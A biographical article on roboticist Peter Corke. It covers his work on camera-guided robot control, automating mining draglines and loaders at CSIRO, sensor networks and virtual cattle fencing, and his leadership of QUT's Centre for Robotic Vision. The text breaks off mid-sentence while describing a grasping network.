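# Peter Corke: a career in robotics from CSIRO to Queensland University of Technology

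## Melbourne and the control of robots by camera, 1981–1995

Peter Corke (born 1959) is an Australian roboticist who studies robots guided by cameras. He worked for 25 years at CSIRO, Australia's national government research agency, before becoming a professor at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane in 2010. He first helped to work out how a camera can guide a robot arm, then automated mining machines, and also taught robotics to people far outside his own university through free software, a textbook and online courses. IEEE.tv's *Robotics History*, a collection of oral histories, sums up his CSIRO years as mining and vision-based control.

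Most of that work belongs to feedback control. A feedback controller, such as a thermostat, repeatedly measures the difference between what a machine is doing and what it should be doing, and issues a correction. A robot arm is a chain of rigid links with a motor at each joint and a tool or gripper at the end. In a conventional arm, the feedback comes from sensors in the joints. These measure the joint angles accurately but can't detect the object the arm is meant to pick up, so if someone moves the object, the arm still goes to the object's old position.

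### From electronics to robots

Corke came to robots through electronics. In Times Higher Education's *Interview with Peter Corke* (2018), he recalls attending a small Melbourne high school where only four pupils in his final year took maths and science, and where the science club could freely use the laboratory equipment. He then studied electrical engineering at the University of Melbourne, where he wrote what would now count as a Trojan horse, a program that gave him administrator rights on a minicomputer. He printed out all the usernames and passwords and slipped them under the door of a professor, who offered him his first job.

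Corke's QUT staff profile, *Peter Corke*, lists a graduate research assistantship at Melbourne in 1981, presumably that job, and then two years as a lecturer in control and computer architecture. He says in Control Design's *2025 robotics honoree shares insights on education, AI and the future* that control theory had engaged him more than any other subject, and the job added real-time computing, in which a program must respond to physical events as they happen. The laboratory's small experiments included a ball on a beam, water levels in connected tanks and eventually a little robot for an open day. According to Robohub's *Robots in Depth with Peter Corke* (2018), a checkers-playing robot, built by serendipity, led him to robotics and machine vision. This may have been the open-day robot.

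Corke says he "accidentally fell into robotics" in 1984, when he joined CSIRO's Division of Manufacturing Technology in Melbourne as an experimental scientist. By 1995 he had risen to principal research scientist. He took his bachelor's and master's degrees in electrical engineering and his 1994 doctorate in mechanical and manufacturing engineering, all at the University of Melbourne. Robohub's *Robotics then and now* lists his doctoral supervisor, Malcolm Good, among the people who inspired him most, along with Richard Paul and Rodney Brooks.

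CSIRO's division did applied work, and most of the early vision projects were intended for a customer. Corke developed camera systems for sorting food at high speed, including a machine for grading and packing prawns, which he described in print with Michael Kassler and Paul Wong in 1993. He also worked on SafeTCam, a traffic-monitoring system on New South Wales highways, whose project team won a Qantas Rolls-Royce engineering award in 1995. As with a moving robot, the computer in both applications had to extract a usable measurement from each image before the scene changed. Corke developed ARCL, an open-source control system for programming robot arms, some years before the free Robotics Toolbox that made him well known among students.

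### The Pennsylvania experiment

Computers of the 1980s were too slow to analyse video as it arrived, so between 1982 and 1984 the CSIRO division designed and prototyped hardware for the task, the APA-512. Corke was on the design team. The unit reduced each image to black and white, grouped touching pixels of the same colour into regions, and computed each region's area, perimeter and the sums needed to find its centre and orientation. It processed ten million pixels a second and output a short list of regions, which engineers call blobs. According to Robohub's summary of the 2018 interview, Corke's interest in moving images began with early experiments with "Blob Vision".

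The manufacturer, Vision Systems Ltd of Adelaide, lent him a unit for his visit in 1988–89 to the GRASP (General Robotics and Sensory Perception) laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania. *Video-Rate Visual Servoing for Robots* (Corke and Paul, 1989) describes how they connected it there to a Puma 560, a common research arm. A workstation searched the list of regions for one of the right colour, size and shape, and set the arm's velocity according to how far that region's centre was from the centre of the image. If the object's true area was known, the number of pixels it covered also gave its distance. The system repeated this loop up to 60 times a second. Much of the earlier literature had assumed slow or stop-start motion, and one camera platform cited in the paper took at least 30 seconds to centre on an object.

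Television cameras of the time added to the delay from processing. They sent each picture as two interlaced halves, or fields, and joining the halves meant waiting one frame. With full frames, the arm responded four frame times late, about 0.13 seconds. When Corke and Paul processed each field separately, at half the vertical resolution, the lag fell to three field times, or 0.05 seconds. Even then, delay had the largest effect on how the control loop behaved.

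They tested the full-frame version with two small lamps set apart and lit one at a time, so that switching between them made the target jump. Their model predicted that the arm would overshoot by 1.5 per cent, but it overshot by 36 per cent. They put this down to the compensator, a filter they had added to stop the arm trailing behind a steadily moving target. They judged the performance very far short of what the frame rate should have allowed. The vision hardware was fast enough, but the controller now limited the system. The system also still needed good contrast between target and background.

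### How visual servoing works

Visual servoing steers a robot continuously from camera measurements, correcting errors in the image while the arm moves. *Visual Servo Control Part I* (Chaumette and Hutchinson, 2006) derives the standard control law in modern notation for a camera on the robot's hand and a stationary target.

Let s be a list of measurements from the current image, such as the coordinates of several points on an object, and let s* be the same measurements when the camera is where it should be. The image error is e = s − s*. A point that lies X metres to the side of the camera's axis, Y metres above or below it and Z metres ahead of the camera appears in the image at x = X/Z and y = Y/Z. These are normalised image units, which do not depend on pixel size.

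When the camera moves, the point moves in the image, and the amount depends on the type of motion:

| Camera motion | Rate of change of x | Rate of change of y |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways, at speed vx | −vx/Z | 0 |
| Up or down, at speed vy | 0 | −vy/Z |
| Forwards, at speed vz | x·vz/Z | y·vz/Z |
| Tilting, at rate ωx | xy·ωx | (1 + y²)·ωx |
| Panning, at rate ωy | −(1 + x²)·ωy | −xy·ωy |
| Rolling about the optical axis, at rate ωz | y·ωz | −x·ωz |

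The factors that multiply the six speeds make up the interaction matrix L, with two rows for each point and one column for each type of motion. If v stands for the six speeds together, the image measurements change at the rate Lv. The designer wants the error to die away exponentially, which means that it should change at the rate −λe, where the gain λ is a positive number that sets how fast. Setting Lv equal to −λe and solving for v gives the control law:

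v = −λL⁺(s − s*)

L⁺ is the pseudoinverse of L, the closest equivalent of an inverse for a non-square matrix. It gives the camera velocity whose effect in the image best matches the one the designer specified. The arm moves at v for a fraction of a second, the camera takes another image, and the computer recalculates v. At least three points are needed to determine the camera's six speeds, but with only three, the error is zero at four different camera positions, so designers usually use more.

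For example, suppose a camera that can only move sideways views a single point 1 m away. The point is 0.2 units from its target, and the gain is 0.5 per second. L is then a single number, −1/Z, so L⁺ is −Z, or −1. The law gives a camera velocity of −0.5 × (−1) × 0.2 = 0.1 m/s. The camera slows down as the error shrinks, and the error halves about every 1.4 seconds.

Now suppose the controller wrongly takes the depth to be 2 m. The same calculation gives 0.2 m/s, double the correct speed. The camera still moves in the right direction and the error still goes to zero, but twice as fast, as if the gain were 1 per second. A robot that took one picture, computed a move and made it without looking again would travel 0.4 m instead of the correct 0.2 m. Visual servoing does not need exact calibration because, with feedback, a calibration error changes the speed of the approach but not the end point.

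The tolerance has limits when all six motions are involved. Chaumette and Hutchinson show that with six measurements the error is sure to shrink as long as the estimate of L⁺ is not too coarse. With more than six, which is the usual case, the method is dependable near the target, but the error is not guaranteed to shrink from every starting position, and the camera can stop with some error left.

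Delay also limits the gain. If the controller's information is τ seconds old, the arm keeps correcting an error that it has already partly removed. In the one-point example, treated as a continuous loop, the camera begins to overshoot once the effective gain times τ exceeds about 0.37, and the swings grow instead of dying out once it exceeds about 1.57. The Pennsylvania delay of 0.13 seconds would thus cap the gain at roughly 12 per second, and the shorter delay of 0.05 seconds at roughly 31. A depth estimate of twice the true value doubles the effective gain and so halves both caps, which is much less of a problem for a slow loop, whose gain is well below them, than for a fast one.

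Corke's 1994 thesis, *High-performance visual closed-loop robot control*, was about fast visual control. The law above assumes that the arm reaches any commanded velocity instantly. A real arm has mass, motors of limited strength and control loops at its joints, and the camera and image processor add delay. Corke treated all of this as one dynamic system, and studied what kind of command the joints should receive and how to stop the arm from trailing a moving target. Pure feedback makes the arm trail because it responds only once there is an error. In the example, if the target moved sideways at 0.1 m/s, it would stay 0.2 units from its desired position, because it takes an error of that size to produce a camera speed of 0.1 m/s. A higher gain would reduce the error, but delay limits how high the gain can be. Corke therefore used feedforward, in which the controller estimates the target's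 velocity and adds it to the command, so that feedback has to correct only the remaining error. He turned the thesis into a book, *Visual Control of Robots*, in 1996.

### The tutorial and the retreating camera

In *Visual Servo Control*, his account of the field, Hutchinson recalls that he, Greg Hager and Corke organised the first workshop on visual servoing in 1994, and that a special section of a leading robotics journal followed. *A tutorial on visual servo control* (Hutchinson, Hager and Corke, 1996) appeared in that section and gave newcomers the geometry, the control theory and a way of classifying the systems. Position-based systems use the image to estimate where the object is in space and steer by that estimate, while image-based systems, like the one in the worked example, steer by the error in the image itself. The tutorial was one of five finalists for the journal's best-paper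 award. Hutchinson now finds some of its notation dated but its classification still sound, and the handbook chapter *Visual Servoing* (Chaumette, Hutchinson and Corke, 2016) is organised around the same two classes.

Image-based control had a flaw, which the French researcher François Chaumette pointed out at a workshop in 1996. If a camera faces a square and only has to roll about its own axis to line up with it, the control law moves each corner in a straight line across the image to its target position. A pure roll would move the corners along arcs, and the straight lines cut inside those arcs. The square must therefore look smaller halfway through, which is only possible if the camera backs away. The camera retreats to about 1.4 times its starting distance for a roll of 90 degrees, and to twice that distance for 120 degrees. At 180 degrees the lines all pass through the centre of the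 image, and the camera backs off towards infinity without rolling. Hutchinson thinks Corke named this the "Chaumette Conundrum".

Corke and Hutchinson worked on the problem when Corke visited the University of Illinois in 1999, partly by reading the French literature, including Chaumette's doctoral thesis. In their 2001 paper, *A new partitioned approach to image-based visual servo control*, they took the forward and rolling motions out of the general control law and gave each its own rule. The angle of a line between two image points sets the roll, and the area that the points enclose sets the forward speed. The controller then accounts for the image motion that these two will cause and calculates the other four speeds from the rest of the matrix. In Chaumette's case the area is already correct, so the camera rolls without moving forward or back. When a point nears the edge of the image,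 a further term adjusts the camera's motion to keep the point in view.

Hutchinson, a co-author, believes that this was the first partitioned system to work purely from image measurements, without rebuilding the scene in three dimensions. The controller still needs some estimate of depth, because the columns for sideways and vertical motion contain Z. The method also does not control the length of the camera's path through space. Rival schemes had weaknesses of their own, which made comparison difficult, and in 2003 Gans, Hutchinson and Corke proposed a set of tests for comparing them in *Performance Tests for Visual Servo Control Systems, with Application to Partitioned Approaches*.

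## Mining machines, field robots and sensor networks at CSIRO, 1995–2009

In 1995 Corke moved to Brisbane and set up a CSIRO research programme in mining automation. Mines already depended on large machines, but Corke (1997) told an industry forum in *Case Study* that most of them still had a human operator on board. Unlike the spaces that engineers arrange for factory robots, a mine changes shape with every load, and its dust, rain and glare interfere with sensors. Engineers call work in such places field robotics, and it occupied Corke for most of his remaining years at CSIRO.

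### The dragline

The programme's largest project was on the dragline, an excavator that strips away the rock and soil, or overburden, above a coal seam. Its house, which holds the motors and the operator's cab, turns on a fixed base and carries a boom about 100 m long. Hoist ropes running over the tip of the boom lift the bucket, and drag ropes pull it towards the house. The operator drags the bucket through broken rock until it is full, lifts it, turns the house to swing it over the dump, empties it and swings back. Each cycle takes about a minute and can move more than 100 tons.

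Corke gave the forum five reasons for choosing the dragline. Draglines were among a mine's biggest capital assets and often its bottleneck, operators differed widely in performance, much of each cycle was spent swinging, and automation looked technically feasible. In *Dragline Automation*, a 2007 history of the project, Winstanley, Usher and colleagues, including Corke, estimated that productivity differed by 20 per cent or more between more and less skilled operators, and that the bucket spent 80 per cent of the cycle moving through the air. The team therefore left the digging to the operator and automated the rest of the cycle, where the most time could be saved and the bucket met no resistance from rock.

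In the 1980s an Australian mine had tried recording an operator's control movements and replaying them. The results were disappointing because operators constantly react to what the bucket is doing, which a recording cannot do. The machine needed feedback, and the bucket's sideways swing was the hardest thing to measure and control.

A dragline has motors for hoisting, dragging and turning, but none that pushes the bucket sideways. If d and h are the lengths of the drag and hoist ropes, φ is the angle of the house and θ is the angle by which the bucket has swung out of the vertical plane through the boom, the swing follows a pendulum equation of the form

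θ̈ = f(d, h, φ, θ)

where θ̈ is the acceleration of the swing angle. The controller can influence θ only indirectly, through the ropes and the turning of the house. When the house starts to turn, the bucket lags behind, and when the house stops, the bucket carries on. A simple pendulum 50 m long takes about 14 seconds to swing across and back, so waiting for the bucket to settle would use up much of a one-minute cycle. The load also pulls the machine around. A full bucket at full reach has about half the inertia of everything else on the dragline.

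Corke's earlier work suggested measuring the swing with a camera. The project had begun in 1993, before his move. The team first used a camera on the wrist of a Puma arm to steady a pendulum hanging from the arm. By the end of 1995 they had a model dragline with a 10 m boom that could turn from side to side while its bucket hung almost vertically. But the computer had trouble distinguishing a bucket of rock from the rock behind it, so the team had to fix an artificial target to the ropes.

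In 1996 they began fitting a system to a working dragline at Meandu, a mine near Brisbane. The sensor had to work day and night, in heavy rain and dust, and measure the position of a bucket between 5 and 100 m away at least three times a second. After a large study, the team gave up on the camera and used two laser scanners to track the hoist ropes rather than the bucket. A Kalman filter, which combines noisy measurements with a prediction of how the target should move, kept the system from following raindrops or the insects that gathered around the dragline's lights.

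Emptying the bucket was harder than the operators made it look. Pulling in the drag rope too sharply afterwards could whip the ropes and set tens of tons of chain thrashing. By the end of 1997 the system could build a small pile of overburden by itself, but the team then had to remove the system from the machine for reasons outside the project. In *Experiments and experiences in developing a large robot mining system*, Corke, Roberts and Winstanley (2000) admitted that they had at first thought the job "just a matter of scaling up". The robotics turned out to be the easiest part, and they had more trouble with the weather, the dynamics of the full-sized machine, the operators' skills and the people involved, including managers.

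### The production trial at Boundary Hill

The team started again in 2001 on an older dragline at Boundary Hill, a mine in central Queensland. Their new system, Dragline Swing Assist, worked like a car's cruise control. The operator marked way-points along a safe route for the bucket, then filled the bucket and pressed a button on the drag lever. The computer lifted, swung, emptied and returned the bucket, using small motors to move the operator's levers and pedals. The operator could override the motors at any time. Because the levers already matched the commands going to the machine, it did not jolt when control passed between operator and computer.

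In 2002 the mine used the system in production for two weeks. The team compared automatic and manual cycle times, excluding digging and grouping the cycles by how far the house had to turn. They recorded 3,042 automatic and 9,193 manual cycles. They had hoped for 10,000 automatic cycles, but maintenance and operating problems at the mine prevented this. Winstanley and colleagues report that about 250,000 tons were moved automatically, while *Dragline Automation*, a paper on the trial by Corke, Winstanley and colleagues (2006), reports over 200,000 tonnes. The figures agree if the tons are American short tons.

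The system matched or beat a skilled operator in some cycles, and did better on the return than on the way out. The team judged it about as skilled as an operator with six months' training. Overall, it lost 3 to 7 seconds a cycle, or 5 to 10 per cent, a poor result for a machine meant to raise productivity. Winstanley and colleagues traced most of the loss to the way-points. The system could not detect the ground, so operators chose routes with plenty of clearance, and it lifted the bucket higher than a person would. The team later found that a software error had added several more seconds to some cycles.

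The team expected the system to match a skilled operator once it could carry the bucket lower, and even that would be useful because operators vary so much. The mine's owners also thought the system put less strain on the dragline, but two weeks was too short to measure any saving in maintenance.

### Terrain maps and digging from Boston

The computer needed an up-to-date map of the ground so that the bucket could skim it safely. The team mounted another laser scanner at the tip of the boom, pointing down, with a precise satellite positioning receiver beside it. The scanner mapped the pit in one full turn of the house. The software divided the ground into squares half a metre wide and kept the highest measurement in each, so errors would tend to leave the bucket too much room rather than too little. Subtracting one map from a later one also showed how much material the dragline had moved,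 which was useful to mine planners even without automation.

The team combined the maps with automatic swinging on a one-seventh scale model in Brisbane, and added automatic digging. In late 2005 a remote operator specified where to dig, where to dump and how many loads to move. The model completed 50 cycles in 52 minutes without help and moved about 5 cubic metres. In other experiments an operator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed it over the internet. NASA supported this work. *Off-world Robotic Excavation for Large-scale Habitat Construction and Resource Extraction*, by Dunbabin, Corke and colleagues, presented it as a step towards digging on the Moon. A signal takes about two seconds to reach the Moon and return, which is too long to control a bucket by joystick, so the machine has to handle the details itself.

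Industry adopted only part of CSIRO's dragline automation work. CSIRO licensed the terrain mapping to LC Engineering, which then worked with the mining technology company MineWare, according to CSIRO's project page, *Dragline Automation*. By 2007, swing assist had reached only what Winstanley and colleagues called a "precommercialization stage". They blamed cultural obstacles more than technical ones, and noted that a project could lose momentum when its champion left the mine. More than 20 years after such work began, MineWare's head said in Coal Age's *Automated Draglines Move One Step Closer to Reality* that a fully automated dragline was still "many, many years away".

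### Underground loaders and rope shovels

The programme had more commercial success underground. A load-haul-dump vehicle, or LHD, is a low loader that carries ore from where it has been blasted to a crusher or truck. It often works beneath an unstable roof, so safety was a good reason to remove the driver. Jonathan Roberts, Elliot Duff, Corke and three colleagues described a self-steering LHD in *Autonomous Control of Underground Mining Vehicles using Reactive Navigation* (2000).

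Their LHD used laser scanners to measure its distance from the tunnel walls and steered to stay clear of them, without a fixed path to follow. It corrected itself if it skidded or drifted. A rough map of the tunnels and junctions gave it hints about where to go. Between junctions, it used its own motion to estimate how far it had travelled. The errors in this method build up with distance, but they hardly matter in a tunnel with only one way forward, so the vehicle fixed its position more carefully only at junctions, where it had to choose a route. *Automation of an Underground Mining Vehicle Using Reactive Navigation and Opportunistic Localization* (2002) reported that a 30-tonne LHD had driven itself at full speed in a test mine and then in a working one.

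CSIRO licensed the system exclusively to Caterpillar, which sold it as MINEGEM. CSIRO's *Load Haul Dump (LHD) Automation* (2004) gives the launch year as 2004 in one place and 2003 in another. It also cites productivity gains of 40 to 60 per cent reported by mines, but does not explain how the mines measured them. The project team was a finalist for an IEEE robotics invention and entrepreneurship award in 2008.

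Corke and Matthew Dunbabin also worked on the rope shovel, which digs into a rock face with a bucket called a dipper and loads trucks. Unlike the dragline project at Boundary Hill, this project addressed the digging itself. Dunbabin and Corke (2006) used a one-seventh scale model to test ways to keep the dipper from stalling in the rock, estimate how full it was and decide when to pull it out.

### The Autonomous Systems Laboratory

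By the early 2000s Corke's colleagues were working well beyond mining, and in 2004 he became research director of CSIRO's new Autonomous Systems Laboratory in Brisbane. AAUTN's *Distinguished Professor Peter Corke*, a profile of him as a national teaching award winner, credits him with founding the laboratory and describes a team of 50 working on sensor networks and on mining, ground, aerial and underwater robots.

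His QUT profile is inconsistent about how long he led the laboratory. The biography gives 2004 to 2009, but the career list ends the post in 2007. The list then shows him leading a sensor networks research theme in 2007–2008 and a wider CSIRO programme in the same field in 2008. The AAUTN profile also places the sensor network post after the laboratory, which supports the 2007 end date.

The flying robots of these years included small petrol-powered helicopters. The team also built Starbug, an underwater robot for surveying coral reefs. Research submarines of the time generally needed a tether or other equipment to navigate a reef. Dunbabin, Roberts and colleagues set out to build a low-cost vehicle that could navigate without such equipment (*A new robot for environmental monitoring on the Great Barrier Reef*, 2004). Dunbabin led the Starbug team, and Corke co-authored the paper.

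Starbug had two slim hulls side by side, and one person could launch it without a crane. Although cameras had failed on the dragline, CSIRO returned to vision as the main sense for Starbug. CSIRO's *Starbug underwater vehicle* (2016) describes it as one of the first underwater robots to navigate mainly by camera, and the same cameras recorded the reef. Satellite positioning does not work under water, so CSIRO also developed acoustic beacons that let Starbug calculate its position from its distance to each one. The project team won state and national engineering awards in 2006.

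Corke joined the editorial board of the *International Journal of Robotics Research* in 2000 and was its founding multimedia editor, responsible for video and other material that accompanied the papers. He was also a founding editor of the *Journal of Field Robotics*, a role that QUT dates to 2006. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) made him a Fellow in December 2007, and he became editor-in-chief of its robotics magazine in 2009.

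### The Fleck

Corke's move into sensor networks began with a disappointing outdoor experiment. In a wireless sensor network, many small devices measure their surroundings and pass the data to one another by radio. In early 2003 he and his colleagues set out 54 commercial devices, called motes, and fixed another to a robotic helicopter. On damp ground, motes only 4 m apart communicated poorly, though they had worked at many times that distance in the laboratory. Standing them on upturned plastic flowerpots helped. The connector on the helicopter's mote was so unreliable that the team packed it with foam and wrapped it in duct tape.

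They decided to make their own device and named it the Fleck, which they thought might be the last unused synonym for a speck of dust. *Wireless sensor devices for animal tracking and control*, by Sikka, Corke and Overs, describes the Fleck as a circuit board about 6 cm square with a processor, a long-range radio and a solar charger. In a side-by-side test with identical antennas, the Fleck's radio reached 700 m, while the newest mote's radio reached 50 m.

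In a winter test in Brisbane, a Fleck with the larger of two solar cells collected more than twice the energy it used in a day, but it stopped just before six in the morning. The battery still held charge, but its voltage was too low for the electronics. The team then redesigned the power supply to run on as little as 1.3 volts.

The original paper credits the Fleck to Corke, Pavan Sikka and Leslie Overs, although The Engineer names Corke as its sole inventor. Earlier versions had already run outdoors for long periods when Sikka, Corke and colleagues described a third in *Fleck* (2007). CSIRO later brought the Fleck sensor network to market with the Tasmanian company Datacall Telemetry, according to Process Online's *CSIRO commercialises WSN system*. Its uses included monitoring salinity in irrigated land and tracking cattle.

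### Fences without wire

Corke's best-known cattle experiment used earlier hardware. With Zack Butler and Ron Peterson of Dartmouth College and Daniela Rus of MIT, he tried to confine cows without a physical fence. Each cow wore a collar with a GPS receiver, a handheld computer, a wireless card and a small guitar amplifier. If the cow crossed an invisible line, the collar played a sound meant to drive it back, such as a barking dog, a roaring tiger or a squealing air brake.

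Butler, Corke and colleagues (2004), in *Virtual Fences for Controlling Cows*, define a fence by a point F on the line and an arrow n, one unit long, pointing at right angles from the line into the permitted area. For a cow at position x, the collar calculates

d = (x − F) · n

This is the cow's distance from the fence in metres, positive on the permitted side and negative on the other. Several fences can enclose a field, and the collar then responds to the one the cow has crossed by the greatest distance. The volume rises in proportion to that distance. The farmer herds the animals by slowly moving F in the direction of n.

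In a computer simulation with 20 cows, the moving fence always drove the herd the right way. When the simulated cows heard the sound, they became stressed and returned to the herd, even if they had first walked in the wrong direction. The researchers warned that this result depended heavily on how they had modelled stress.

The real cows belonged to a small dairy herd at Cobb Hill, a farm in Vermont. In early tests, some cows reacted to a sound, often by looking up or walking a few steps forwards, but soon got used to it. Others never reacted. For the main experiment, the researchers put collars on six cows and set two fences across a field, one after the other. The volume setting rose by 7 per cent for each metre past the first fence. The amplifier reached its limit at a setting of about 40 per cent, so the sound stopped getting louder less than 6 m past that fence.

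Neither fence contained the cows. They generally noticed the sounds but ignored them or did not connect them with their location. Two cows with good position data slowed down by about a third while the first fence was sounding, from 0.38 to 0.26 m/s and from 0.59 to 0.39 m/s. Both differences were statistically significant, but the researchers compared each cow with itself earlier on the same walk. Cows also slow down when they start to graze, so the sound may not explain all of the change. Butler and colleagues concluded that the sounds "were not very effective".

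Earlier research had shown that cattle respond well to electric shocks, but the team decided against using shocks, partly out of squeamishness and partly because the cows had names and were almost pets. The team also worried about milk production and had to meet Dartmouth's legal requirements.

The next collars carried Flecks. In November 2005 Corke and Sikka fitted them to 15 cattle on a CSIRO research farm in Queensland, to track the animals rather than steer them. Their paper *Results from the Farm* reports that the collars ran for an average of 3.8 days. Each radio message reached about half of the other animals, and some carried as far as 800 m. An earlier collar had a raised antenna, which the cattle destroyed within hours by rubbing it against trees or chewing it.

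The engineers worked with livestock scientists on later research into controlling cattle, and members of both groups co-wrote *The Design and Evaluation of a Mobile Sensor/Actuator Network* (Wark, Crossman and colleagues). CSIRO's virtual fencing technology won a Queensland industry award in May 2009, Corke's last year at the agency. It later reached farms as eShepherd, a neckband that CSIRO's *Virtual fencing* describes as a joint product with the company Gallagher.

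## Professor, centre director and teacher at QUT, 2010–2023

Corke moved to QUT in January 2010, according to Inside State Government's *QUT robotics education pioneer honoured with global award*. He had not held a regular university post since his Melbourne lectureship ended in 1983. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *RAS 2025 ICRA Brochure* (2025) credits him with establishing a robotics group at QUT that became one of the largest of its kind. Jonathan Roberts and Matthew Dunbabin, who had worked with him on CSIRO's mining machines, later joined QUT. His QUT profile lists early national grants for robots that navigate by sight (2011) and for farm robots suited to zero tillage, or growing crops without ploughing (2012).

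### A magazine about working systems

Corke was also editor-in-chief of *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine*. QUT dates the post from 2009, but his first issue came out in March 2010 and his last in June 2013.

The society behind the magazine also publishes research journals, called Transactions, for advances in theory and experiment. In *What Makes Our Magazine Different?*, Corke (2010) complained that many of the magazine's technical papers looked like Transactions papers, with an emphasis on novelty and many equations and references, and that reviewers judged them on those things. Under the magazine's guidelines, articles were supposed to be readable and to present new results to practising engineers through working systems. An engineer who wants to build a similar machine needs details of how it was built, which a journal paper can often leave out.

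He had arrived with a plan he called the "magazine manifesto". *First Anniversary as an EiC* (Corke, 2010) describes new columns on topics such as starting a company and answering reviewers, and a YouTube channel, moderated by Roberts, for videos of real robots. He also wanted more tutorials, which were among the magazine's most cited articles. *New, New, New* (Corke, 2012) reports that he had changed the review form so that its questions suited a magazine. It is hard to tell what readers thought of these changes. The magazine went to 7,943 members and affiliates in mid-2011, according to *Changes for Betterment* (Corke, 2011), but almost none of them sent him feedback in his first year, which surprised him more than anything else that year.

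In 2012 the magazine published a tutorial that Corke wrote with Robert Mahony and Vijay Kumar on quadrotors, small helicopters with four rotors. By then Mahony, of the Australian National University (ANU), was also working with Corke on a much bigger plan.

### The Centre for Robotic Vision

In July 2012 the Australian Research Council (ARC), which funds university research, invited bids for new Centres of Excellence. Corke and Mahony proposed one that would reunite robotics with computer vision, the analysis of images by computer. The Australian Centre for Robotic Vision's *2015 Annual Report* (2015) explains how the two fields had separated. Early researchers put cameras on robots, but their computers were too slow to extract much information from the images. In the 1990s robots began to measure distances with affordable laser rangefinders, and computer vision researchers turned to medical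 images and photographs on social media. Corke had also switched from a camera to lasers on the dragline. With faster computers and better algorithms, the Centre hoped to make the camera a cheap and powerful sensor for robots again.

QUT led the Centre, with ANU, Monash University and the University of Adelaide as its Australian university partners. Other partners included CSIRO's Data61 and several overseas institutions, among them Oxford, ETH Zurich and the French institute INRIA, where François Chaumette worked. Over seven years, the ARC contributed A$19 million and the four universities A$6.6 million, a total of A$25.6 million.

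Sources disagree about when the Centre began because it started in stages. The education minister approved the funding on 17 December 2013, and the Centre formally commenced on 1 January 2014. It became fully operational on 21 July 2014, once the partners had signed their legal agreements, and Research Data Australia's *ARC Centres of Excellence* dates the grant from that day. The official launch was on 9 March 2015. The Centre closed on 31 March 2021. Its executive had decided in 2018 not to seek a second term, according to the Centre's *Who we are*.

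Corke was director throughout, apart from a sabbatical at Oxford in the second half of 2015, when Ian Reid of Adelaide was acting director. Much of the job was recruiting people and getting researchers in four cities to work together. He also pushed them to commercialise their work, and the Centre's *2019 Annual Report* (2019) names four start-ups that came out of it. One was Dorabot, where Corke was chief scientist.

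In his last director's report, part of the *2020 Annual Report*, Corke counted 378 journal articles, 523 conference papers and 13 robots. The Centre had attracted more than $52 million from government and industry, about twice its original funding. It had planned to support 24 research fellows and 80 doctoral students, and it trained 45 fellows and 100 research students, though only 39 of the students had finished by then. Corke acknowledged that women made up 27 per cent of delegates at the Centre's 2020 conference, short of its goal of half.

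Some of the robots had other backers. QUT's commercialisation arm paid for the development of COTSbot, an underwater robot that finds and kills crown-of-thorns starfish on the Great Barrier Reef. Members still later voted COTSbot one of the Centre's ten best achievements.

In November 2019 QUT announced a successor, the Centre for Robotics, with Corke as director and Michael Milford as his deputy, so Corke ran two centres at once for more than a year. The new centre reported over $12 million in research income for 2020. According to its page *Our People*, it now has more than 100 full-time researchers. Its listed projects include Antarctic monitoring, a covered test ground for lunar robots and a military vehicle programme with the arms company Rheinmetall. Corke was director or co-director until 2023, and Milford succeeded him.

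### Cartman

The Centre's best-known success came in July 2017, when its team won the Amazon Robotics Challenge in Nagoya, Japan, against 15 other teams. Amazon wanted robots that could pick mixed goods out of a pile, a job people still did in its warehouses.

In the final, each robot had to stow 16 items from a container into its own storage boxes, which already held 16 others. It then had to find ten ordered items and put them into cardboard boxes. Half the items were new to the teams, who received them only 45 minutes before the run.

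The year before, the team had used a Baxter, a commercial robot with jointed arms, and had come sixth in picking and fourteenth in stowing. A jointed arm has to turn several joints at once to move its hand in a straight line, and its elbow can hit the shelf. The team therefore built a frame with three straight rails at right angles, like a gantry crane, and named it Cartman because engineers call such a robot Cartesian. The disadvantage, as McTaggart, Morrison and colleagues (2017) note in *Mechanical Design of a Cartesian Manipulator for Warehouse Pick and Place*, is that a Cartesian robot can reach less space than a jointed arm for the room it takes up. Cartman's wrist had a suction cup at the end and, on the opposite side, a two-fingered gripper for things that suction couldn't hold, such as gloves.

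*Cartman* (Morrison, Tow and colleagues, 2017) describes how the robot learned the new items. The team photographed each item in seven poses, and software separated it from the known background. This took about seven minutes. The team spent most of the remaining time retraining a neural network that assigned each pixel to an item. To choose where to apply suction, the software scored points on the item's surface, weighting distance from the edge at 75 per cent and curvature at 25 per cent. If the camera could not measure depth reliably, as with shiny or black objects, Cartman aimed for the middle of the item.

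The network made many mistakes when the box was cluttered, so the team added a second check. Scales under the containers measured the weight of whatever Cartman lifted. If it did not match the item the network had identified, the software looked for another item that did. If there were several candidates, Cartman held the object up to a second camera.

These checks seem to have mattered more than skill at grasping. The paper compares the finalists from video of their runs, and four of them appear here:

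| Team | Successful grasps | Average time per attempt | Errors per item handled | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Robotic Vision | 63% | 30 s | 4% | 272 |
| NimbRo | 58% | 29 s | 0% | 235 |
| Nanyang | 53% | 32 s | 4% | 225 |
| MIT-Princeton | 66% | 25 s | 0% | 115 |

MIT-Princeton's robot was faster and more accurate than Cartman, the winner, but scored less than half as many points. The scores diverged late in the picking task, when the remaining items were buried under others. Cartman kept moving unwanted items aside until it found the last ordered one, and was the only robot to pick every ordered item available to it.

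Cartman was still much slower than a person. The paper gives its speed as about 120 picks an hour, against about 400 for a human, but that overstates its rate of successful picks. In a 7.2-hour test, Cartman made 863 attempts, or 120 an hour, but only 622 succeeded, or 86 an hour. People had to step in ten times to correct a wrongly identified item.

Corke's contribution to the win is hard to separate from the Centre's, and it would be wrong to call Cartman his robot. He directed the organisation that supported the research, and he is the second-last of 22 authors on the paper, which does not list each author's contribution. Jürgen Leitner, the last author, explained the design to the press, and New Atlas reported that the team had put in more than 15,000 hours.

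### Grasping objects that move

Corke was more directly involved in a paper the following year, *Closing the Loop for Robotic Grasping* (2018), which he co-wrote with Douglas Morrison and Leitner. It addressed a problem similar to that of the Pennsylvania experiment. Neural networks had become good at choosing where to grip an unfamiliar object, but many took from about a second to more than ten seconds to do it. The robot then had to reach for the object without looking again.

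The slow methods proposed many possible grips and scored them one at a time. The new network, GG-CNN, scored a grip at every pixel in a single pass. Its input is a depth image I, in which each pixel records a distance, and its output is three more images of the same size:

M(I) = (Q, Φ, W)

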